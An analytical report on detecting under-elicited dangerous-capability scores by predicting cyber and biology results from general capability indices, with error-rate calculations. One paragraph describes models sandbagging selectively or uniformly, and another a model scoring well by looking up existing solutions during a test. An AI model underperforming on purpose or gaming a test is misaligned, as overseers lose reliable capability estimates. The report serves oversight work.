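AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro estimate the models' general capability. The table lists closed models with similar results and how much earlier their developers released them.

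| Open-weight model | General capability (CAISI) | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Simulated network (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, about 8 months | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, about 6 months | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months |

On short cyber tasks, both open-weight models match newer closed models than the ones they match in general capability. A curve fitted to the open-weight models could therefore predict slightly too high a score for closed models and cause false alarms. The open-weight models don't have this advantage on the simulated network. The comparison is rough because the closed models they match come from different companies and the institutes used different tests.

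Earlier open-weight models were relatively weak in cyber. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek V3.1, CAISI found that the model trailed American models most in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which followed in November, was only a modest improvement, especially in cyber and mathematical reasoning. A correction estimated on those models might be wrong for GLM-5.2.

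CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also allows a small numerical test. On a general capability scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten, GPT-5.4 mini has 749 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 999. On a set of hard capture-the-flag exercises, the two closed models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 32% and 46%. Linear interpolation between the logits of their scores predicts 35% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI reports 32%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the exercises and counts cyber results in the general scale.

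None of these tests used strong elicitation throughout. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI turned off the external filters on the closed models it tested but did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into all the models. It limited each capture-the-flag exercise to 1 million tokens, by a weighted count.

The institutes' scores are still useful as a minimum standard, because a developer who knows its own model should usually do at least as well as a competent outsider making an ordinary effort. A curve fitted to these scores would not show the highest score a model could reach, but weak testing by developers would not lower the curve. Scores obtained with ordinary effort are also somewhat noisy. For GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, CAISI first reported 21.4%, and its later joint assessment with AISI gives 24%,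 a difference of about 0.15 logits.

### Extending the curve to the frontier

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, so an analyst has to extend the curve beyond its data. At the pace assumed earlier, a lag of 4 to 7 months equals about 4 to 10 ECI points.

If the relation stays a straight line in logits, the extra error is tolerable. Suppose the calibration set contains 12 open-weight models at two-point intervals from an ECI of 133 to 155, with a scatter of 0.35 logits. By the formula given earlier, the curve's error is 0.10 logits at the average capability, 0.19 at the best open-weight model's level and 0.30 for a closed model 8 points above that. With the other errors from the worked example, the total error rises from 0.45 to 0.53 logits, and the cut-off falls from 50% to 47%.

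A change in the relation between general capability and dangerous-capability scores would be a bigger problem. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capability, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. If the leading closed models are better at cyber tasks than open-weight models of equal general capability, the expected score will be too low. A weakly tested closed model could then avoid being flagged, which is the problem the open-weight models were supposed to solve.

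The latest joint tests show that open-weight models can fall far behind closed ones on the most serious tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never achieved arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any program on the target) on ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's score of zero, like any score at the floor, gives no basis for predicting the closed models' result.

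ExploitBench's partial-credit scores give the analyst more information: Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

An analyst can test how well the extension works by predicting the cyber score of an older closed model. Claude Opus 4.6 is a good candidate because both institutes have tested it. The analyst would fit the curve only to open-weight models that were available when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, then compare the prediction with the institutes' results. Repeating this for other closed models would show whether the errors are random or tend to go in the same direction. If the predictions were consistently off by 0.5 logits in the same direction,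 for example, the analyst could adjust later predictions by that amount.

Waiting for open-weight models to catch up also removes much of the extrapolation. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, its scores on AISI's short tasks matched those of Opus 4.6 from February. If the calibration set included models at this level, an analyst could recheck a February report without extending the curve. The result would come too late to influence the release, but it could show whether a developer regularly tests its models weakly.

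### Differences between open and closed models

Benchmark tuning could bias the curve even within its range. If a developer optimises an open-weight model for popular benchmarks, the model's general capability looks higher than it is, and its cyber or biology score looks low by comparison. Fitting the curve to such models makes the expected scores for closed models too low.

The choice of general benchmarks can greatly affect how capable a model appears, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as closed models released 2 months earlier. CAISI used a suite it had fixed in advance, which included non-public tests, and put the model about 8 months behind. This 6-month difference equals 6 to 9 ECI points, or 0.9 to 1.35 logits at the slope used earlier. An error of this size could cancel the whole correction for weak elicitation.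 CAISI doesn't establish whether tuning or DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks caused the difference. In either case, an analyst can test for the bias by recalculating general capability from private benchmarks alone.

Distillation could have a similar effect, and The Decoder suggests it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak exploit results. To check this, testers could compare models known to be distilled with others of the same general capability. Testing the effect of filtered training data needs a similar comparison, like the one between gpt-oss and o4-mini.

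The gain from strong elicitation may also depend on how capable the model is. gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up, so extra training and attempts helped little. A model without those weaknesses might benefit much more. This would be consistent with AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large token budgets. Testers could check this by running weak and strong open-weight models with both small and large budgets. If the gain grows with capability, a fixed correction would be too small for the most capable closed models.

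### Who could do this, and what they could publish

AISI and CAISI are the most obvious candidates to run such a programme because they already test open and closed models in the same way, and developers have given them closed models without some of the usual safeguards. For biology, analysts could check the predictions against SecureBio's scores for older closed models, after correcting those scores for refusals.

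Running the tests can be cheap. AISI estimates that one 100-million-token run on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Ten runs would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, excluding staff and the work of building the test.

Retraining a model could cost far more than stopping it from refusing. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars, but OpenAI has not said what it spent on their study. For scale, training gpt-oss-120b itself took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million at $2 an hour. Wallace and colleagues also lacked the capacity to retrain their comparison models. A cheaper programme could stop every model from refusing and fully retrain only two or three, chosen to cover a wide range of capability.

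The retrained models would be dangerous, and nobody could recall them once others had copied them. OpenAI kept its versions private and described the training only in general terms. Publishing detailed results carries a smaller risk. An attacker could use a list of how much each model gained to choose which one to download, and a breakdown by skill to see which training is worth the effort.

An institute could instead publish each test's difficulty and slope, with the margin of error and the number of models used to estimate them. An analyst needs little more to calculate an expected score. But outsiders could not verify the curve from those figures, so the institute would have to let independent reviewers examine the individual results in confidence.

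## Whose benchmark scores should go into the prediction?

Errors in a model's general benchmark scores carry over into its expected dangerous-capability score. In the earlier worked example, a model with an ECI of 155 had an expected cyber score of 68% and a cut-off of 50%. If inflated benchmark results raised its ECI to 160, the expected score would rise to 82% and the cut-off to 68%, so a properly tested model would have about an even chance of being flagged. If depressed results lowered its ECI to 150, the cut-off would fall to 32%, and the report of 40% that the analyst flagged earlier would pass.

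One wrong benchmark score has a much smaller effect than that. If an index gives equal weight to *k* tests with similar slopes, an error of *x* logits on one of them moves the expected score by about *x*/*k* logits. An error of 1 logit therefore matters five times as much for a model with four benchmark scores, the minimum for an ECI value, as for one with twenty. Errors that affect every model equally mostly cancel out, so the errors that matter most are those that raise or lower the new model's scores relative to the calibration set.

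### What developers gain from each score

A developer wants high general scores to attract customers, but may want low dangerous-capability scores to avoid expensive safeguards. The check relies on this conflict. A developer could avoid a flag by lowering its general scores as well, but its model would then look worse to buyers. If weak testing lowered a cyber score by 2 logits, the developer would have to lower the model's ECI by about 8 points to bring the residual back to the cut-off, which would make the model look roughly six to eight months out of date.

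Developers do seem to push general scores upwards. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which didn't fit the model's results in mathematics and in other games. OpenAI read some of the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Enabling two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, or by 1.4 logits. OpenAI's reasoning was much the same as in the four-step check, but applied to a score that it wanted to be higher.

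Developers can inflate their models' scores without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Most of the published scores were above the median score the same model got across a range of plausible prompts. A developer could produce this pattern by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

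The other half of the incentive argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where a high score can also be a selling point. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra advertises 100% on ExploitBench, which the programmer Simon Willison compares with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. Developers who want to impress buyers have a reason to test cyber skills thoroughly, which makes the check less necessary for cyber scores. But if some developers inflate their cyber scores and those scores enter the calibration set, the expected score will be too high for everyone else. Developers have less reason to inflate biology scores, since few customers want a model that is good with pathogens.

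The incentive argument fails altogether for models that a company uses only internally, because the company has no buyers to impress with them. Outsiders can't run these models either, so Epoch AI has no results of its own for them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives a Cyber-ECI but no general ECI for the early version of Mythos Preview, so an analyst couldn't calculate an expected cyber score for it from the public index. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for the most dangerous models even before release.

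It also fails for a model sold on one skill. A company that sells a programming assistant loses almost no sales if the assistant does badly on science questions or puzzles, but those low scores would pull down its general index and therefore its expected biology score. For a cyber test, the analyst could use Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering, which covers the skill the company has a reason to show at its best.

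Selective reporting is harder to classify, because it lets a developer look good without changing any scores. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did. This selection works against the developer, because it raises the expected dangerous-capability score and makes a flag more likely. A developer who wanted to avoid the check could instead publish few general scores, and outsiders could fill the gap only after release.

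### How far reruns differ from developers' figures

Developers' reported scores on simple exam questions closely match independent results. Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for one leading model from each of eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025. For the seven models whose developers had published a score, the reported score was on average 1.1 points higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But with so few questions per test, the comparison was too small to detect an inflation of less than about 4 to 6 points for any one model.

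There are exceptions even on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. After correction for guessing, the gap is about 0.5 logits. Epoch AI attributes it to different test settings, but can't say which, because developers often don't publish their prompts.

The best-known disagreement of 2025 was over the FrontierMath score of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced a score of over 25% in December 2024. When it released the model the following April, Epoch AI measured about 10%, a difference of at least 1.1 logits. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, and that the higher one came from a version with more computing power than the public model. The two organisations may also have used different sets of problems. An analyst who used the higher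 figure would have estimated the capability of a model that was not publicly available.

An independent score can also be too low. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffolding and token budget. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond result to rule out errors in its set-up. That check is sensible, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent harness works well. Formatting can also lower scores. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model didn't give its answers in the required form.

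It is hard to say how common such disagreements are, because few people repeat a test that someone else has run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. In a broader count of pairs with more than one source, the share was only 7.2%. Neither figure allows for random error.

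Published reports seldom give enough detail to explain a gap. For 180 pairings reported by both a developer and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the records included basic settings such as temperature (which controls randomness) and the token limit. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of this information on average, and the developers' contained none. Comparisons within a single report can be just as hard to interpret. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Eight of the teams had rerun the competing models in a common set-up, while 22 had copied at least some of the competitors' scores from elsewhere.

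### What the harness adds

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect scores on a general benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from two harnesses, both run by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

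| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest without it. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. In the Standard harness, the effort setting alone changed the score by up to 45 points, so even "GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness" doesn't identify a single score.

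Both results are valid, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Mixing the two can distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. That comparison puts Astra's gain over Sol at 9.4 logits, but the gain is 3.0 logits when both models use the same harness.

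Neither figure affects the ECI at present, because ARC-AGI-3 isn't among its benchmarks. The same problem could still arise in Epoch AI's own tests. Epoch AI has described running OpenAI's models through an interface called Chat Completions, though its methods may have changed since. OpenAI now calls this interface a legacy product and recommends one that retains reasoning. Using Chat Completions should make little difference when a model answers one question at a time, but it could lower scores on long tasks such as those in SWE-bench Verified.

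The fairest general-capability score for the check is one obtained in the same way as the calibration models' scores. If those models all ran in a plain harness, a score from the developer's best harness will make the new model look too capable. The prediction will then be too high, and the model's dangerous-capability score will look too low.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Epoch AI considers this a particular concern for MATH Level 5, the hardest part of MATH, because developers have trained many models on similar problems. A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench by looking up existing solutions. The test environment contained the complete history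 of each software project, including later changes.

Leaks inflate the index only for the models that benefit from them, so they don't cancel out. The same is true of benchmark tuning, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it.

Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers and 40% of those in its hardest tier. Epoch AI now rescales the old scores to allow for these errors. If the highest achievable score is 57%, a raw score of 40% becomes 70%, an increase of 1.3 logits, while a raw score of 5% becomes 9%, an increase of only 0.6 logits. Without the correction, the errors would therefore have lowered strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, and the expected dangerous-capability scores of the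 strongest models would have been too low. If a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the score on the corrected version.

Unequal test conditions also weaken predictions, even when every question is sound. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, gathered 5,371 scores from developers' reports on 148 benchmarks. They ranked the models on some of the benchmarks and checked how well that ranking matched results on others. When they excluded 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in test settings, the average correlation rose from 0.794 to 0.815. The exclusion also changed the mix of subjects, which may explain part of the gain. All the eligible benchmarks together still predicted better than a selected suite of ten, so an analyst should remove doubtful scores without reducing the index to a few benchmarks.

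### Where the ECI gets its scores

The ECI draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI sorts the benchmarks by where the scores come from.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, ExploitBench, METR's time horizons |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, Cybench |

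The mix is better than it may look. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. It relies on the other two sources to limit this bias, because they publish results whether or not the model does well. The benchmarks in the third group are also mostly old and easy. Nearly all leading models do well on them, so they should have little influence on a new model's index value.

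The outside leaderboards are less uniform. Ho and colleagues note that these leaderboards generally don't use the same scaffold for every model, and Epoch AI relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify results that others submit. The ECI also takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. This suits a comparison with well-elicited dangerous-capability scores, but a model tested in many settings has more chances to score high.

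Only two of the 59 benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, test cyberattack skills, and none tests hazardous biology or chemistry, so the ECI includes little of what it would be used to predict in those fields. It is less suitable for predicting AI autonomy scores, because METR's time horizons are now part of the index. Ho and colleagues could use the time horizons as a separate test of their method in 2025, but anyone who repeated that test with today's published ECI would be predicting the time horizons from an index partly calculated from them.

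Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks, depends much more on scores reported by developers. In the earlier edition that Epoch AI describes, the scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, simulated networks and version of CVE-Bench all came from OpenAI's system cards.

A low Cyber-ECI may therefore reflect weak testing by the developer, and an analyst who used it to predict one of OpenAI's cyber scores would be relying on OpenAI for both the prediction and the score it is checked against. Only OpenAI's models have scores on some of these tests, so equally weak testing of all of them would hardly change their Cyber-ECI values.

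### Leaving out the test being predicted

When a test is part of the index used to predict its score, a low score on it also lowers the prediction, so the shortfall looks smaller than it is. With *k* equally weighted tests, a shortfall of *x* logits appears as about *x*(1 − 1/*k*). For a model with twenty benchmark scores, the shortfall would look only 5% smaller, but for one with four it would look a quarter smaller. If two of the four were cyber tests with the same shortfall, it would look half as large as it is.

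Other indices are more exposed to this than the ECI. CAISI's general scale gives equal weight to five fields, one of which is cyber, so a shortfall across all cyber tests would appear roughly a fifth smaller. The scale has other advantages, because CAISI runs the tests itself and gives all models the same scaffolding and token budgets.

The solution is to recalculate the index without the test in question, for both the new model and the calibration models. Outsiders can do this for the ECI with Epoch AI's public code. They should also leave out related tests, since a developer that tests weakly on one set of hacking exercises may do the same on the next. Lin and Lin similarly withheld whole families of benchmarks that shared questions or origins. Removing every cyber test from the ECI would mean dropping only two benchmarks.

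A second index can show whether the result depends on the choice of scale. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the ECI to measure how far the models in academic papers trail the best ones available, and kept Chatbot Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for comparison. The Artificial Analysis index is useful when scores are sparse. In a September 2026 snapshot of 14 Artificial Analysis benchmarks, Lin and Lin found scores for 64% of model-benchmark pairs, compared with 10% in the developers' reports.

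### Rules for choosing the scores

**The prediction should use independent runs where they exist,** preferably those in which one tester ran the new model and the calibration models in the same harness. The tester should first reproduce a few published results, including at least one on a long task with tools, so that a faulty set-up isn't mistaken for a weak model.

**The general scores and the dangerous-capability score should come from the same checkpoint**, with the reasoning effort stated for both. This information is often missing. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

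**The expected score should be calculated separately from each source's scores.** Entering a developer's score and an outsider's rerun as two different benchmarks would count the same test twice. When Lin and Lin added reruns as separate benchmarks, the combined weight of 13 benchmarks rose from 34% to 44%.

Suppose independent runs give a model an ECI of 152, while the developer's figures imply 157. The expected scores on the same cyber test as before are then 57% and 74%. If the developer reports 45%, the residual is −0.50 logits by the first estimate and −1.25 by the second. With a cut-off of −0.74, the analyst would flag the report only when using the developer's figures. The developer may have inflated its general scores, or elicited the model's abilities better on the benchmarks it uses for marketing than on the cyber test. The analyst should therefore ask for the harness, the token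 budget and the number of attempts on both kinds of test.

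## How often would a flag be wrong, and what would it miss?

Even with sound benchmark scores and a well-fitted curve, the check will flag some models whose developers tested them properly and pass some whose developers did not. Requiring a larger gap between predicted and reported scores before flagging a model reduces wrong flags but misses more cases of weak testing. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common weak testing is, which nobody knows.

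### The two error rates

The earlier worked example had an expected score of 68%, an assumed standard deviation of 0.45 logits and a cut-off at a residual of −0.74, chosen to give a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose weak elicitation lowers a model's score by 1 logit. The residual is then the ordinary scatter minus 1, so it falls below the flagging threshold of −0.74 whenever the scatter is below +0.26. That is 0.58 standard deviations above the average, so if the scatter is normally distributed, the check catches 72% of such reports and misses 28%. If the shortfall is half a logit, the scatter has to be below −0.24, or 0.53 standard deviations below the average, and the check catches 30%.

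In general, for a shortfall *δ* and a standard deviation *s*, the share caught at a 5% cut-off is

Φ(*δ*/*s* − 1.645),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The check catches over 99% of 2-logit shortfalls, but a shortfall has to reach 1.1 logits before it catches 80%. If the standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 0.45, the catch rate falls to 51% for 1 logit and 21% for half a logit.

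### Base rates

A 5% false-alarm rate means that the check flags 5% of the reports that are not under-elicited. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many reports are under-elicited and by how much. If 10 of 100 reports are under-elicited by 1 logit, the check flags about 7 of those 10 and 5% of the other 90, or 4.5, so about 60% of the flags are correct. If the 10 shortfalls are only half a logit each, the check flags 3 of them and still raises 4.5 false flags, so most flags are wrong.

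The table covers different numbers of under-elicited reports and different cut-offs. A flag counts as true if the developer under-elicited the model, whether by accident or on purpose.

| Under-elicited reports per 100 | Cut-off | False flags | True flags if each shortfall is 1 logit | True flags if each shortfall is half a logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
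| 2 | 10% | 9.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.7 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 5% | 3.5 | 21.5 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 10% | 7.0 | 24.8 | 13.0 |

At the 5% cut-off, more than three quarters of the flags are false if weak testing is rare, but most are true if it is common. The figures in the bottom three rows are optimistic, however, because they rely on a curve fitted only to well-tested models. If 30 of every 100 reports were weak, some would probably be in the calibration set and lower the expected scores.

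These figures are averages over all flags, but a score just below the cut-off is much weaker evidence of under-elicitation than one far below it. If 10 in 100 reports are too low by 1 logit because of under-elicitation, a reported score of 49% in the worked example has about a 32% chance of being one of them, while a score of 40% has about a 74% chance.

The table also leaves out models that really are weak in the tested field. Suppose 10 of the 90 properly elicited models lost 0.75 logits of real ability because their developers filtered the training data or avoided training the skill. The check would flag about half of them, which would double the number of false flags to about 9, and fewer than half of all flags would be correct. Developers who make their models safer in this way would also have to answer questions more often than others.

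### Many tests on one model

Developers usually report several dangerous-capability tests for each model. If a properly tested model takes ten tests, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, and the residuals are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In practice, a model's residuals are correlated across tests. If its ECI is too high, its expected scores on all ten tests are too high. In the worked example, the error in the ECI has a standard deviation of 0.26 logits and accounts for a third of the total variance (0.26²/0.45²). This alone gives the residuals on tests with similar slopes a correlation of about 0.33. Strengths and weaknesses that affect several tests raise the correlation further.

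| Correlation between residuals | Chance of at least one false flag in ten tests | Average number of flags when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.33 | 30% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 3.3 |

Correlation makes a properly tested model less likely to get any flag, but the average stays at half a false flag per model, so the false flags are concentrated on fewer models. Three flags on one model may look like independent evidence when a single error in estimating its general capability caused them all.

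An analyst can limit false flags in several ways, and each works best on a different kind of weak testing. The table compares four rules for a model with ten tests and a correlation of 0.33. The third column gives the chance of flagging the weak test when only one test's score is too low, by 1 logit. The fourth gives the chance of at least one flag when all ten scores are too low by half a logit.

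| Rule | False flag on a properly tested model | One test short by 1 logit | All ten short by half a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag each test at 5% | 30% | 72% | 83% |
| Flag each test at 0.5% | 4% | 36% | 38% |
| Flag the average of the ten residuals at 5% | 5% | 10% | 54% |
| Compare each test with the average of the other nine, at 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 5% |

**A stricter cut-off** is the simplest remedy, but it halves the chance of finding a single weak test.

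**Pooling the residuals** is better at finding a developer who tests everything a little too weakly. If ten residuals were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.14 logits. With a correlation of 0.33, it is 0.28, and more tests can't reduce it below 0.26 because they all share the error in the model's ECI. Pooling over several of a developer's models would reduce that error too, provided the errors in their ECI values are mostly independent. But a large shortfall on one test almost disappears in the average.

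**Comparing a model's tests with one another** removes the error in its ECI, because that error affects all ten residuals about equally. This makes a single weak test easier to find but hides uniform weakness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a similar result for sandbagging by models. A check for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, with a cut-off that flagged 10% of genuine results, detected selective sandbagging but largely missed uniform sandbagging. Uniform sandbagging showed up instead as a drop in estimated ability compared with the model's genuine answers, but an outsider with only the developer's report doesn't have those answers.

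An analyst who reviews many reports at once can instead limit the share of flags that are false with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The analyst sorts *m* results from most to least surprising and finds the last one whose probability under ordinary scatter is no more than *k*/*m* times the allowed share, where *k* is its place in the list. That result and every one above it are flagged. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used this method on 32 statistical tests of what makes benchmark scores predictable. If ten of 100 reports had 1-logit shortfalls and the allowed share were 20%, the method would flag about six reports, one of them wrongly, and miss about half of the shortfalls.

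### Developer effects

None of these remedies corrects for a company whose models regularly score above or below the general curve. Suppose one company's models score half a logit below the curve on cyber tests because it trains them mainly for other things. The check's false-alarm rate for that company is then 30% instead of 5%. If another company's models score half a logit above the curve, the check catches 30% of its 1-logit shortfalls instead of 72%.

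The obvious solution is to add a developer effect to the prediction:

expected logit = *α*(*C* − *D*) + *g*,

where *g* is the average residual of the developer's earlier models on that kind of test. A company whose models usually score half a logit low would have a *g* of −0.5, and its new model would face a correspondingly lower prediction.

But *g* also absorbs habitual under-elicitation. If a developer has always tested so weakly that its cyber scores are 1 logit too low, *g* approaches −1 and the next weak report looks normal. The chance of a flag falls from 72% to about 5%, the same as for a developer that tests properly. The correction still catches a single lapse by a developer that usually tests well.

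Statisticians often shrink estimates of developer effects towards zero when there are few data. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and the developer has published five earlier reports. The estimate of *g* would then be about 70% of the average past residual. If that average is −1, the analyst lowers the expected score by 0.7 logits and has about a one-in-six chance of flagging the next 1-logit shortfall. Shrinkage therefore preserves only a little of the check's power to detect a shortfall that recurs across a developer's reports.

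The analyst could more safely estimate *g* from scores that outside testers obtained under equal conditions, because these would reflect the company's training choices but not its testing habits. If no such scores exist, the analyst can calculate the residual with and without the developer effect. A report that looks anomalous only when that effect is left out could come from a specialised company or one that habitually tests weakly, and the analyst has to ask which.

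The evidence is mixed on whether companies differ enough to need this correction. Ho and colleagues found company patterns on coding and image benchmarks, which supports making it. Zhu tested whether each of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in his price study worked differently for different developers. Three crossed the usual 5% significance threshold, compared with an average of 0.5 expected by chance. Only one, the OTIS Mock AIME, would pass a threshold ten times stricter, which accounts for running ten tests.

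Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 public benchmarks, then repeated the predictions for each model without the other models from its company. The errors did not clearly increase, although one of their two measures came close to statistical significance. Removing the models with the most similar scores, whatever their company, did increase the errors. A model's pattern of scores may therefore matter more for prediction than which company made it, at least on general benchmarks. The company could matter more in fields such as virology, where some companies filter their training data.

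### Why the real rates are unknown

All the rates so far depend on an assumed standard deviation and a normal distribution, and there are too few dangerous-capability scores to check either assumption well. Zhu's data contain only 22 scores on Cybench. If an analyst fitted a line to 22 scores and found a standard deviation of 0.45 logits, the 95% interval for the true value would run from 0.34 to 0.65. A cut-off of −0.74 meant to flag 5% of properly tested models could then flag anywhere from about 1.6% to 13% of them.

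The shape of the error distribution matters most for strict cut-offs. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' predictions of general benchmark scores, the 95% intervals were 1.8 times as wide as the 80% intervals. With normally distributed errors, they would be 1.5 times as wide. A Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, closely matches the 1.8 figure. If errors on dangerous-capability tests had that shape, and the analyst knew their standard deviation but assumed normality, the 5% cut-off would flag 4% of properly tested models. The 0.5% cut-off would flag 1.1%, more than twice the intended rate, so dividing the cut-off by the number of tests would prevent fewer false alarms than expected.

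The relation between general capability and test scores can also change between model generations. Zhu found that six of the nine linking benchmarks he could test by release year worked differently for older and newer models, and these results would remain significant after correcting for nine tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models from either the oldest or the middle third, and errors were significantly larger when they used the oldest third. Past residuals may therefore understate the errors for the next frontier model, as they would have when Claude Mythos Preview's cyber scores jumped in 2026.

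Miss rates are harder to measure than false-alarm rates because there are so few confirmed cases of under-elicitation. An evaluator would have to rerun the tests for a random sample of unflagged reports, because following up flags gives no information about the reports that passed. The sample would have to be large. If the evaluator found no under-elicitation in 20 reruns, up to 14% of unflagged reports could still be under-elicited, at 95% confidence. In the example with ten 1-logit shortfalls per 100 reports, the true share among unflagged reports would be only about 3%.

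### A validation that could run now

The most direct way to estimate the false-alarm rate is to apply the check to past models as if each had just come out. No published study appears to have done this for dangerous-capability scores. Two backtests on general benchmarks are similar, but they measure the size of prediction errors and do not count flags.

One is the comparison of six forecasting methods by Pimpale and colleagues, which included few frontier models.

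Zeng and Papailiopoulos' test is closer to what the check requires. They predicted the scores of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only models released before each one and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

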